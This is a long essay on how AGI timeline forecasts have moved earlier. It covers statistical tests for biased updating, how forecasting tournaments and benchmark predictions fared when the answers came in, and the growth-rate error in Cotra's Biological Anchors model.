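Real AI forecasts are smoother than this. In a smooth forecast, the true date is equally likely to fall before or after the median, so decisive evidence is equally likely to move the median earlier or later. If the forecast has a long late tail, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's do, the moves to later dates will be bigger, so the median should move later on average. Lewis's argument therefore explains repeated earlier shifts in the mean much better than in the median, and nearly all published AI forecasts are medians.

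It is safer to apply the rule to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. Cotra gave such a probability for 2036 and later raised it from 15% to 35%. A forecast that starts at 15% is usually more likely to fall than to rise, so lopsidedness doesn't obviously explain her revision, although she also changed her definition, so the two numbers don't describe quite the same event. The mean date has the further problem that it isn't finite if the forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving.

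### What waiting does to a forecast

Even without news about AI, a forecaster learns each year that AGI has not arrived yet. The simplest model of this effect assumes a constant hazard, meaning that as long as AGI hasn't arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next short period is always the same. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is e^(−0.05t). The median wait is the time at which this chance falls to one half, which is ln 2 / 0.05, or 13.9 years.

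If a year passes without AGI and nothing else changes, the hazard is still 5% and the median is still 13.9 years away. The median date therefore moves one year later with each such year. A forecaster who repeats "about fourteen years" for a decade could be consistent.

The mean wait at this hazard is 20 years, so the mean date also slips by a year each year. This is consistent with the expectation rule, because the 95% chance of a one-year delay was balanced by about a 5% chance that AGI would arrive during the year, which would have brought the date forward by about 19.5 years. But people forecast AGI's arrival only while it hasn't happened, so only the delays appear in the record.

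Probabilities for a fixed deadline fall for the same reason. At a 5% hazard, the chance of arrival before the deadline is 39% with ten years left, 22% with five years left and 5% with one year left. A reply to *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes a forecaster who sees a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years. In a typical week without a catastrophe, her probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe happens, it jumps to 100%.

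Waiting alone can push a forecast's median date later even if the hazard isn't constant, but it can never move the median earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the coming year, and the year passes without AGI. She removes that year from her distribution and scales up the rest, so her new median is her old 55th percentile. If she had given the year only a 1% chance, the median would barely have moved.

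Between December 2024 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for AGI slipped by one to two years. A forecast with a constant yearly chance of AGI would have slipped by about as much, so this is poor evidence that Metaculus users became more sceptical about AI. Waiting pushes the date later, so it can't explain the move from about 2070 to 2031. Users could have seen evidence that AI was progressing faster than they expected, changed their minds about what AGI requires, or corrected an earlier mistake.

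### How far a probability can grow

According to Carlsmith, a sound forecaster's probability should have at most a 1 in x chance of ever reaching x times its present value. For example, it should have at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever becoming ten times as large.

The limit follows from the expectation rule. Suppose a forecaster's probability is now 10%, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches 40%. If we stop following her forecast once it reaches 40%, her average final probability is at least q × 40%, since her probability can't be negative in the other cases. Under the rule, that average must equal her current 10%, so q is at most one quarter.

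If a forecaster's first forecast was sound, she therefore had at most a 1 in 4 chance of going from 10% to 40% for AGI by 2035. Such a move is a little suspicious, but a 1 in 4 event is not rare. The true chance could be much lower, for instance if she expected to learn very little in the meantime. A move from 1% to 40% is much more suspicious, because its chance was at most 1 in 40.

How we chose the forecaster also matters. If we follow a hundred sound forecasters who all start at 10% and hear different news, up to 25 of them could reach 40% at some point. We would learn nothing about bias by picking out one of those 25 afterwards.

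Carlsmith applies the limit to his own forecast. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. In 2021 he should have given such an increase less than a 50% chance. He considers whether he had seen enough worrying evidence to justify the change, and allows that he may have been wrong in 2021. He also warns against keeping a forecast low just to be consistent with an old one, since the forecaster may never have thought carefully about how the old one might change.

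The limit does not apply to falling dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 99% chance that AGI is 10 years away and a 1% chance that it is 2,000 years away. Her mean is about 30 years. Decisive evidence has a 99% chance of cutting that mean to 10 years, a fall of about two-thirds. Anyone who sees only the two means, and not the small chance of a very late date, could easily conclude by mistake that she had been much too cautious.

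### Testing for correlated revisions

Economists have tested forecasts for slow updating since at least the 1980s. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used the fact that if a forecast already contains everything the forecaster knows, past revisions should not help to predict the next one. The test compares successive forecasts of the same event by fitting a straight line:

next revision = b + λ × last revision + error

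If the forecasts are sound, the slope λ is zero. A positive slope means a move in one direction is usually followed by another in the same direction, a sign of under-reaction. A negative slope means forecasters tend to reverse their moves, as they would after over-reacting. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of them.

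The forecaster in the table above would pass this test, even though a move to an earlier date makes another such move more likely. The test uses the size of the revisions as well as their direction, and her rare moves to a later date are large enough to cancel her frequent small moves to an earlier one.

An average forecast can look more sluggish than the individual forecasts behind it. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) applied the test to nearly 190,000 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. For average forecasts made shortly before the end of the year being forecast, the slope was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones. If the average had fallen by one percentage point over three months, a reader could expect it to fall by about another 0.4 points over the next three. Individual forecasters were substantially less sluggish.

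Suppose some news justifies moving an AGI date from 2050 to 2040, and each year the news reaches half of the people who haven't yet heard it. The average date goes from 2050 to 2045, then to mid-2042, then to early 2041. Each revision is half the size of the last, so λ is 0.5. A planner could have predicted the later movements of the average, even though each person moved all the way to 2040 on the day they heard the news. This is a reason to be careful with Metaculus and the surveys, which combine many people who pay different amounts of attention.

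There are also far too few AI forecasts for this test. The four AI Impacts surveys give three revisions to the date for high-level machine intelligence, of 1, 13 and 5 years earlier. These make only two pairs of neighbouring revisions, and a straight line always fits two points exactly. Its slope is about −0.67, which would suggest over-reaction if two points were enough to judge by. The slope is negative even though the date moved earlier every time, because the line's constant term, b, absorbs the steady drift. For a sound forecast b should be zero as well, but three revisions are not enough to test that either. The surveys also report medians, which don't have to follow the rule.

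### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that uses probabilities instead of dates. It is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

A forecast's movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and its uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the forecaster follows the expectation rule, her average movement must equal the average fall in her uncertainty. Her average movement will be smaller than that fall if she under-reacts and larger if she over-reacts.

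Their example is someone watching two tosses of a fair coin, who wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, she drops to 0% and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, so her movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

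Suppose the forecaster who went from 10% to 40% for AGI by 2035 did so in three steps of ten points. Each step contributes 0.1 squared, or 0.01, so her movement is 0.03. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.24. If she keeps climbing in ten-point steps until AGI arrives and she reaches 100%, her total movement will be 0.09, equal to her initial uncertainty. If she makes the same first three revisions but then drops from 40% to zero in one step because AGI fails to arrive by 2035, the total will be 0.19, about twice the average for a sound forecaster.

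Even a finished series of forecasts may not show whether the forecaster updated soundly or too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances very slightly. If he wins, a sound observer's probability will have risen in hundreds of tiny steps, with hardly any total movement. An observer who updates too slowly could leave the same record. They conclude that nobody can reject a single series for moving too little.

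For the main version of their test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across independent series. A question that starts at 50% produces an average movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known, so reaching 3 would take about 12 such questions. At a starting probability of 10%, it would take about 34. AGI can arrive only once, so questions about AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040 are not independent. Augenblick and Rabin also acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one outcome, which is the bias people suspect in AI forecasts.

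A series of dates is even harder to test. There is a proof that, if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was, any series of mean forecasts, however erratic, could be very likely for some sound forecaster. So we can't tell from headline dates without ranges whether the forecaster moved too much or too little.

Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, the movement was close to what the fall in uncertainty justified. Nordhaus's results point to under-reaction, but Augenblick and Rabin did not find it in general when they had enough data, so we can't assume that every kind of forecaster updates too slowly.

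### When forecasters share their news

Counting revisions is an unreliable way to judge whether a forecaster is sound. As the table of test results showed, even one sound forecaster can have a 20% chance of revising her mean earlier five times in a row. That chance would be 1 in 32, or about 3%, if sound revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way.

Counting how many forecasters moved earlier is even less reliable, because they learn from the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT. If five people respond to one piece of news in the same way, and that news is equally likely to point to earlier or later dates, the chance that all five move earlier is 1 in 2. If each instead has a 90% chance of moving in the direction of the news, independently of the others, the chance is ½ × (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), or about 30%.

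Allowing for shared news greatly affects how strongly we should suspect bias. Suppose we start with a 30% probability that a group of five forecasters is biased towards moving too slowly, and that a biased group would have a 60% chance of producing five earlier revisions. Seeing five earlier revisions then raises the probability of bias to 89% if we wrongly treat them as independent, but only to 47% if we allow for shared news as above. These inputs are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones, and the answer depends heavily on them.

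The same caution applies to people who predicted early dates for AGI before others did. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd correctly gives 90% and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. The crowd will move towards her on nine of them, and she will appear to have seen the answer first. But her one miss is penalised so heavily that her average squared-error score is worse than the crowd's (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better). Forecasters who expected AGI early may have understood something that others missed, but the crowd's movement towards them is weak evidence that they did.

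Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often overreact to recent news than underreact. He would test this by comparing forecasts with outcomes on many questions. Events that a forecaster puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether that was her first forecast or her fifth. If her first forecasts pass this check but her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she has been updating too slowly.

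## Which way forecasts erred when the answers came in

A run of revisions can only suggest that forecasters were biased, but outcomes can show which way they erred and by how much. We can't yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but we can check some of the many forecasts made on smaller questions about AI. Forecasts of AI test scores were mostly too low. The other forecasts missed in both directions, and some were far too confident.

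### Forecasts that were too slow

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of them, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows are benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems.

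| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. One such miss could be bad luck, but the superforecasters gave low odds to all four results.

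The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence for the experts' view, because the same few years of progress in language models produced all four results and they are therefore not independent. The true ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

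Both groups expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, and their climate forecasts were less accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe as much to optimism about technology as to insight into AI.

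The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says simple rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before the tournament. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress, and that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the actual MATH scores fell in "the far right tail" of the distributions that experts and superforecasters had given.

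The two reviews disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by more than forecasters did. The other review finds that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the most, and that Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. The contests therefore show clearly which way most people erred, but they are a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust.

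The LEAP panel has made similar errors more recently. In late 2025 its members forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

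The miss looks less dramatic as a count of problems. One reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A system that can solve only 14% of such problems would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and companies test many systems. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, but 15 problems are too few to show how much ability had improved.

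In spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the length of the longest task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

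The question is about the longest horizon reached, so the answer can't fall below 3 hours and 6 minutes unless METR revises its figures. If the horizon doubles once more before the end of December, all three medians will be far too low. The median expert doesn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, although eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away.

### Forecasts that were too fast or missed both ways

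Early forecasts on Metaculus leaned slightly the other way, toward expecting too much progress. In the years before ChatGPT, its users answered 41 questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The median forecasts a quarter of the way through each question's life implied that 17 or 18 of these developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions had been independent and the forecasts well calibrated, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%. But progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others, so the true chance was higher and the evidence of excessive optimism is weak.

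Metaculus users had also forecast 16 quantities with a fairly clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI. Progress was faster or less safe than they expected on eight of these, and slower or safer on the other eight. Some of the misses had little to do with what AI could do. For example, Bitcoin miners pushed up the price of graphics chips, and performance on some tasks did not improve because nobody seemed to have worked on them.

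The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for that year with what happened. It gave each measurable prediction a pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

That figure depends on how the group averaged its results. It averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time-horizon prediction scores 66% when compared with the graph the group originally published, which contained an error, and 104% when compared with a typical run of the group's model.

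One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct answers.

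The group graded the scenario again in August 2026 and used 75% as its working figure, up from 65%. The rise is poor evidence that AI sped up, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the evaluation. The group's biggest numerical error was now on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. The group also found no sign of the merger of China's AI projects that the scenario had described for mid-2026.

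These grades compare progress with a scenario that moved faster than some of its writers expected. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, both men's medians were later, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in late 2027. The AI Futures Project moves this to mid-2028 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The same results that show the scenario was too fast would therefore suggest that Lifland's forecast was too slow.

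*2025 in AI predictions* lists several failed predictions by individuals who expected progress too soon. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his own company would have AGI, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

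People who distrust early dates usually point to self-driving cars. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and most cities still had no such service years later. Making a car that can drive itself in one place turned out to be much easier than making one that can drive itself almost anywhere.

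AGI could follow the same pattern as self-driving cars if a demonstration comes long before a system reliable enough to replace people. But the best-known failed dates for self-driving cars came from people selling them. Those failures are a good reason to discount predictions by the heads of AI companies, and a weaker reason to discount surveys or forecasting panels.

### Test scores and effects in the world

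A survey at the start of 2025 asked the same people to forecast both test scores and wider effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the results for the 421 participants, most of whom came from AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter. They were unusually confident of fast progress, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Some also gave an 80% range.

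| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
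| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

These forecasters did well on test scores, except on Cybench, where some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in case they drew scrutiny. Expecting fast progress seems to have protected them from the large errors of 2022. Their worst error was on revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

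Forecasts of AI's effects on the world erred in both directions. Customers paid for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, but public concern about AI grew less than they expected, and voters' priorities hardly changed.

A 2021 blog post by Kokotajlo about what AI would look like up to 2026 shows a similar split. He underestimated how quickly AI would improve, predicting that it would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in late 2022. But he overestimated how quickly people would put AI to use. He expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

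The 2025 survey also gives a small example of over-reaction. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result. Those who answered afterwards were closer, but their median was about 10% too high.

### Ranges that were too narrow

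A forecaster whose errors mostly fall on one side should move her median. If her errors fall on both sides but are too large for the range she gave, she should keep the median and widen the range.

If forecasters had judged their uncertainty correctly, the answer would have fallen in the middle half of the forecast for about eight of the 16 quantities on Metaculus. It did so for two, both of them about the number of papers researchers would publish on a topic. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do this badly only about once in 480 tries. But the misses were evenly split between faster and slower progress than forecast, so moving every forecast earlier would not have fixed the problem.

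Participants in the 2025 survey judged their uncertainty better. Across all seven questions, about 77% of their 80% ranges contained the answer. But everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so this is a test on seven events rather than on hundreds of forecasts. People who gave a range may also have thought harder than those who didn't. On revenue, where the median was worst, the ranges were also much too narrow.

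The distinction matters for an AGI forecast because widening the range can raise the chance of early arrival without changing the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and has a median of 2040. If she decides that her range is too narrow, she might raise the 10% to 20% and keep the same median. A planner who looked only at the median would miss that the chance of AGI by 2030 had doubled.

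### From a test score to an AGI date

When AI reaches a benchmark score years before a forecaster expected, she has to decide how much of that error applies to her AGI date. Suppose she predicted in 2025 that AI would master a benchmark in 2035 and that AGI would follow 15 years later, in 2050. AI then masters the benchmark in 2030, five years early.

When AI passes a test earlier than expected, a forecaster who had predicted AGI in 2050 may conclude that the test was easier than she thought and is weak evidence about AGI, and keep her date. She may think that AI has completed a necessary stage early but that the next stage will still take 15 years, which gives 2045. Or she may think that all of AI is progressing twice as fast as she expected, so the next stage will take seven and a half years and AGI will arrive around 2037. The same surprise can therefore lead to dates up to 13 years apart.

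People who make similar forecasts of test scores can disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose dates for AGI are far apart. An important reason is that they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people with later dates. But their forecasts were no more accurate. The people with later dates scored slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

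Similarly, participants in the 2022 tournament who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not hold noticeably different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This comparison concerns risks, not AGI dates, and most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, it does not support the idea that we can find the best long-range forecasters by picking the best short-range ones.

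The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. Both groups thought he very likely wouldn't, so if he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, which is weak evidence about which group forecast better.

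### How surprises get counted

Early successes are easier to notice than late ones. When an AI system wins a gold medal, it makes the news and people look up who had thought it unlikely, but there is often no event to report when a predicted date passes without a result.

Suppose 100 forecasts are wrong, 50 too slow and 50 too fast, and writers mention 80% of the slow ones but only 20% of the fast ones. A reader will see 40 forecasts that were too slow and 10 that were too fast, and will wrongly conclude that forecasters usually underestimate AI.

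Of 41 Metaculus questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved at the time of the count, and six of those seven events had come earlier than the median forecast. This is weaker evidence that forecasts were too late than it seems, because most of the questions were about distant events. The questions that had resolved were therefore bound to be mainly those whose events happened early.

When the unresolved questions are included, however, there is no sign that forecasters were too slow. They had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by then, and their probabilities implied that about six or more of the 11 would happen, but only four did. They had given each of the other 30 events a chance below 25%, and three of those happened, which may be more or fewer than they expected.

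Selection also affects the stronger evidence. The institute's summary of the 2022 tournament gives probabilities for four AI results, although the resolved questions included other signs of AI progress. Two of the four results were on MATH and MMLU, where Steinhardt's forecasters had already underestimated progress, so treating his contests and the tournament as separate evidence partly counts the same surprise twice. The institute also highlighted LiveCodeBench Pro from a survey with many other questions, most of which have not resolved.

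The same caution applies to judging individual forecasters. *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 post that "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. The post's accuracy is evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than it seems, because many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021 and we remember his post partly because it did well.

A fairer count uses questions chosen in advance and includes every answer. The five benchmarks in the 2025 survey meet that condition. Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, but only barely on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The median forecast was clearly too low on Cybench and OSWorld and clearly too high on SWE-bench Verified.

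## Why the estimates moved earlier

Several explanations could account for the move to earlier dates. The models behind the forecasts may have contained a wrong number, or AI progress may have sped up after people made their forecasts. Forecasters may also have reacted too weakly to what they already knew, copied one another, or listened to company leaders with a commercial interest in AI. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different things about the next revision.

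| Explanation | What should happen to forecasts next |
|---|---|
| A wrong number in a model | One jump when the forecaster corrects it, then no drift |
| Faster progress than people had reason to expect | A jump as people learn the new pace, then moves in either direction |
| Under-reaction | More moves to earlier dates until forecasters catch up |
| Copying other forecasters | Many people moving together, sometimes too far |
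| Company leaders' incentives | Dates that are always too early, but no trend unless the incentive grows |

### The wrong number in Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 model, Biological Anchors, is the clearest case of a wrong number, because she wrote down her assumptions and later writers could check them. She began by estimating how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, using a weighted average of comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by one human brain or by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. GPT-3, the most advanced system of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the model, puts the gap between GPT-3 and her estimate at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion.

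Cotra then estimated how fast AI companies would cross it. They could spend more money, buy more computing for each dollar, or find algorithms that needed less computing for the same result. Multiplying the yearly growth in all three gives the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how well the algorithms use it.

The review takes its figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Crox mainly graded Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, but most of his criticisms apply to both versions. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. They were close on spending and on the price of computing. Their main mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. They also made a smaller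 mistake by not accounting for companies training each system for longer.

Cotra's main source for the 30% was a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that recognise images. By 2019, a program needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. The computing required had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like this one, whereas nobody could yet measure progress in reducing the computing needed for transformative AI. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and that readers might well prefer a different figure.

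Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and fast on the hardest ones.

At a constant growth rate, the number of years needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The table shows the effect of correcting Cotra's assumptions one at a time.

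| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| With algorithms improving at the AlexNet rate | 4.7 times | 18.0 |
| With algorithms improving at the actual rate | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| With longer training runs and other small corrections | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Cotra's choice of a slower rate therefore added 3.6 years, and her reliance on an easy task added another 4.9. Starting from 2020, the crossing ends in about 2042 with her figures and 2032 with the actual ones. Her published median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually, which this simple calculation ignores.

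Many critics of the model objected instead to its biological comparisons, but these affect the date less than they appear to. If Cotra's estimate of the computing needed was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by 1.8 years at her growth rate and by about one year at the actual rate. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one would hardly change the result.

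A wrong growth rate can also make a forecast drift. Suppose a modeller updates her figure for companies' effective compute each year but keeps assuming that it grows 3.6 times a year. After one year, companies have covered 1.03 of the twelve orders of magnitude, not the 0.56 she expected, and her date moves about ten months earlier. The same thing happens every year until she changes the growth rate. If she corrects the rate instead, her date jumps about ten years earlier and then stops moving. A planner who sees a model's date moving earlier should therefore ask whether the modeller has corrected the rate or only the starting point.

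The error also affects how much warning people would get. In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. An increase of that size takes 7.2 years at the old growth rate and 3.9 years at the actual one, without counting any speedup from AI helping to develop AI.

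Astral Codex Ten reports that Epoch AI's figures move Davidson's version of the model to 2030, which matches current opinion. The growth figures alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox raising his estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate, which is much harder to measure than growth. We know that the old growth rate was wrong, but matching current opinion doesn't test the model, so 2030 is still unconfirmed.

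Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's 2020 model was overconfident because it used single numbers for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. As the table shows, rates of algorithmic progress that were all defensible in 2020 give waits of 13 to 22 years. A model that allowed for the whole range would have given more probability to the early 2030s, even with the same median.

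Yudkowsky argued that a forecast based on one route to AGI will be too late, because people will also look for other routes. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Researchers haven't yet needed another route, but he was right that the possibility of other routes favours dates before 2050. Other considerations favour later dates, such as possible regulation and the need for enormous investment, which Cotra (2022) listed in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

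The wrong growth rate explains why an influential model gave a late date, but it explains little of the general shift to earlier dates. Cotra's ten-year revision came mainly from a lower bar for transformative AI and ways of training it with less compute. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys were probably not using her model. They may have made a similar mistake about algorithms in their own informal estimates, but nobody asked them about it.

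### Faster progress and better evidence

Forecasters may have been right to expect slow progress at first and to change their minds later. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capabilities. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the best score on this index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI credits much of the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

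If the old rate was about 8 points a year, a forecaster in early 2024 who thought AGI was 60 points away would have expected it in seven and a half years. At 15 points a year, it would take four. She could reasonably move her date more than three years earlier, even if she had made no mistake in her first forecast. After that, she would have no reason to expect another move in the same direction. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year, so the pace has been fairly steady since it rose.

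The timing rules out acceleration as the main cause. The survey median had already moved 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023, and Cotra had revised her date in 2022. She and Davidson also predicted the surge in spending fairly well, so it gave little reason to revise her model. Acceleration can explain some of the later revisions, but not the largest ones.

The evidence also improved. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that cautious people used to have good reason to dismiss early dates, because the case for those dates rested on contestable theories such as the comparison between a brain and a training run. They can now look at METR's time horizons, which measure what AI systems can do, and at how much customers pay for those systems. Someone who gives direct measurement much more weight than theory would have moved her date earlier when the measurements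 appeared, even if AI progressed exactly as Cotra had predicted.

This would justify a large but limited revision. Under the expectation rule, a sceptic about early AGI should have asked in 2020 how likely good measurements were to appear, and what she would think if they showed fast progress.

Schubert's critics doubt that the new measurements show as much as he thinks. In a reply to his article, Yarrow Bouchard points out that revenue would also grow if AI had many profitable narrow uses but was nowhere near AGI. Bouchard also objects that we can infer little about the future from a trend unless we know what causes it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who extends a revenue curve for ten years, but it applies less to METR's trend, because researchers have a plausible explanation for it.

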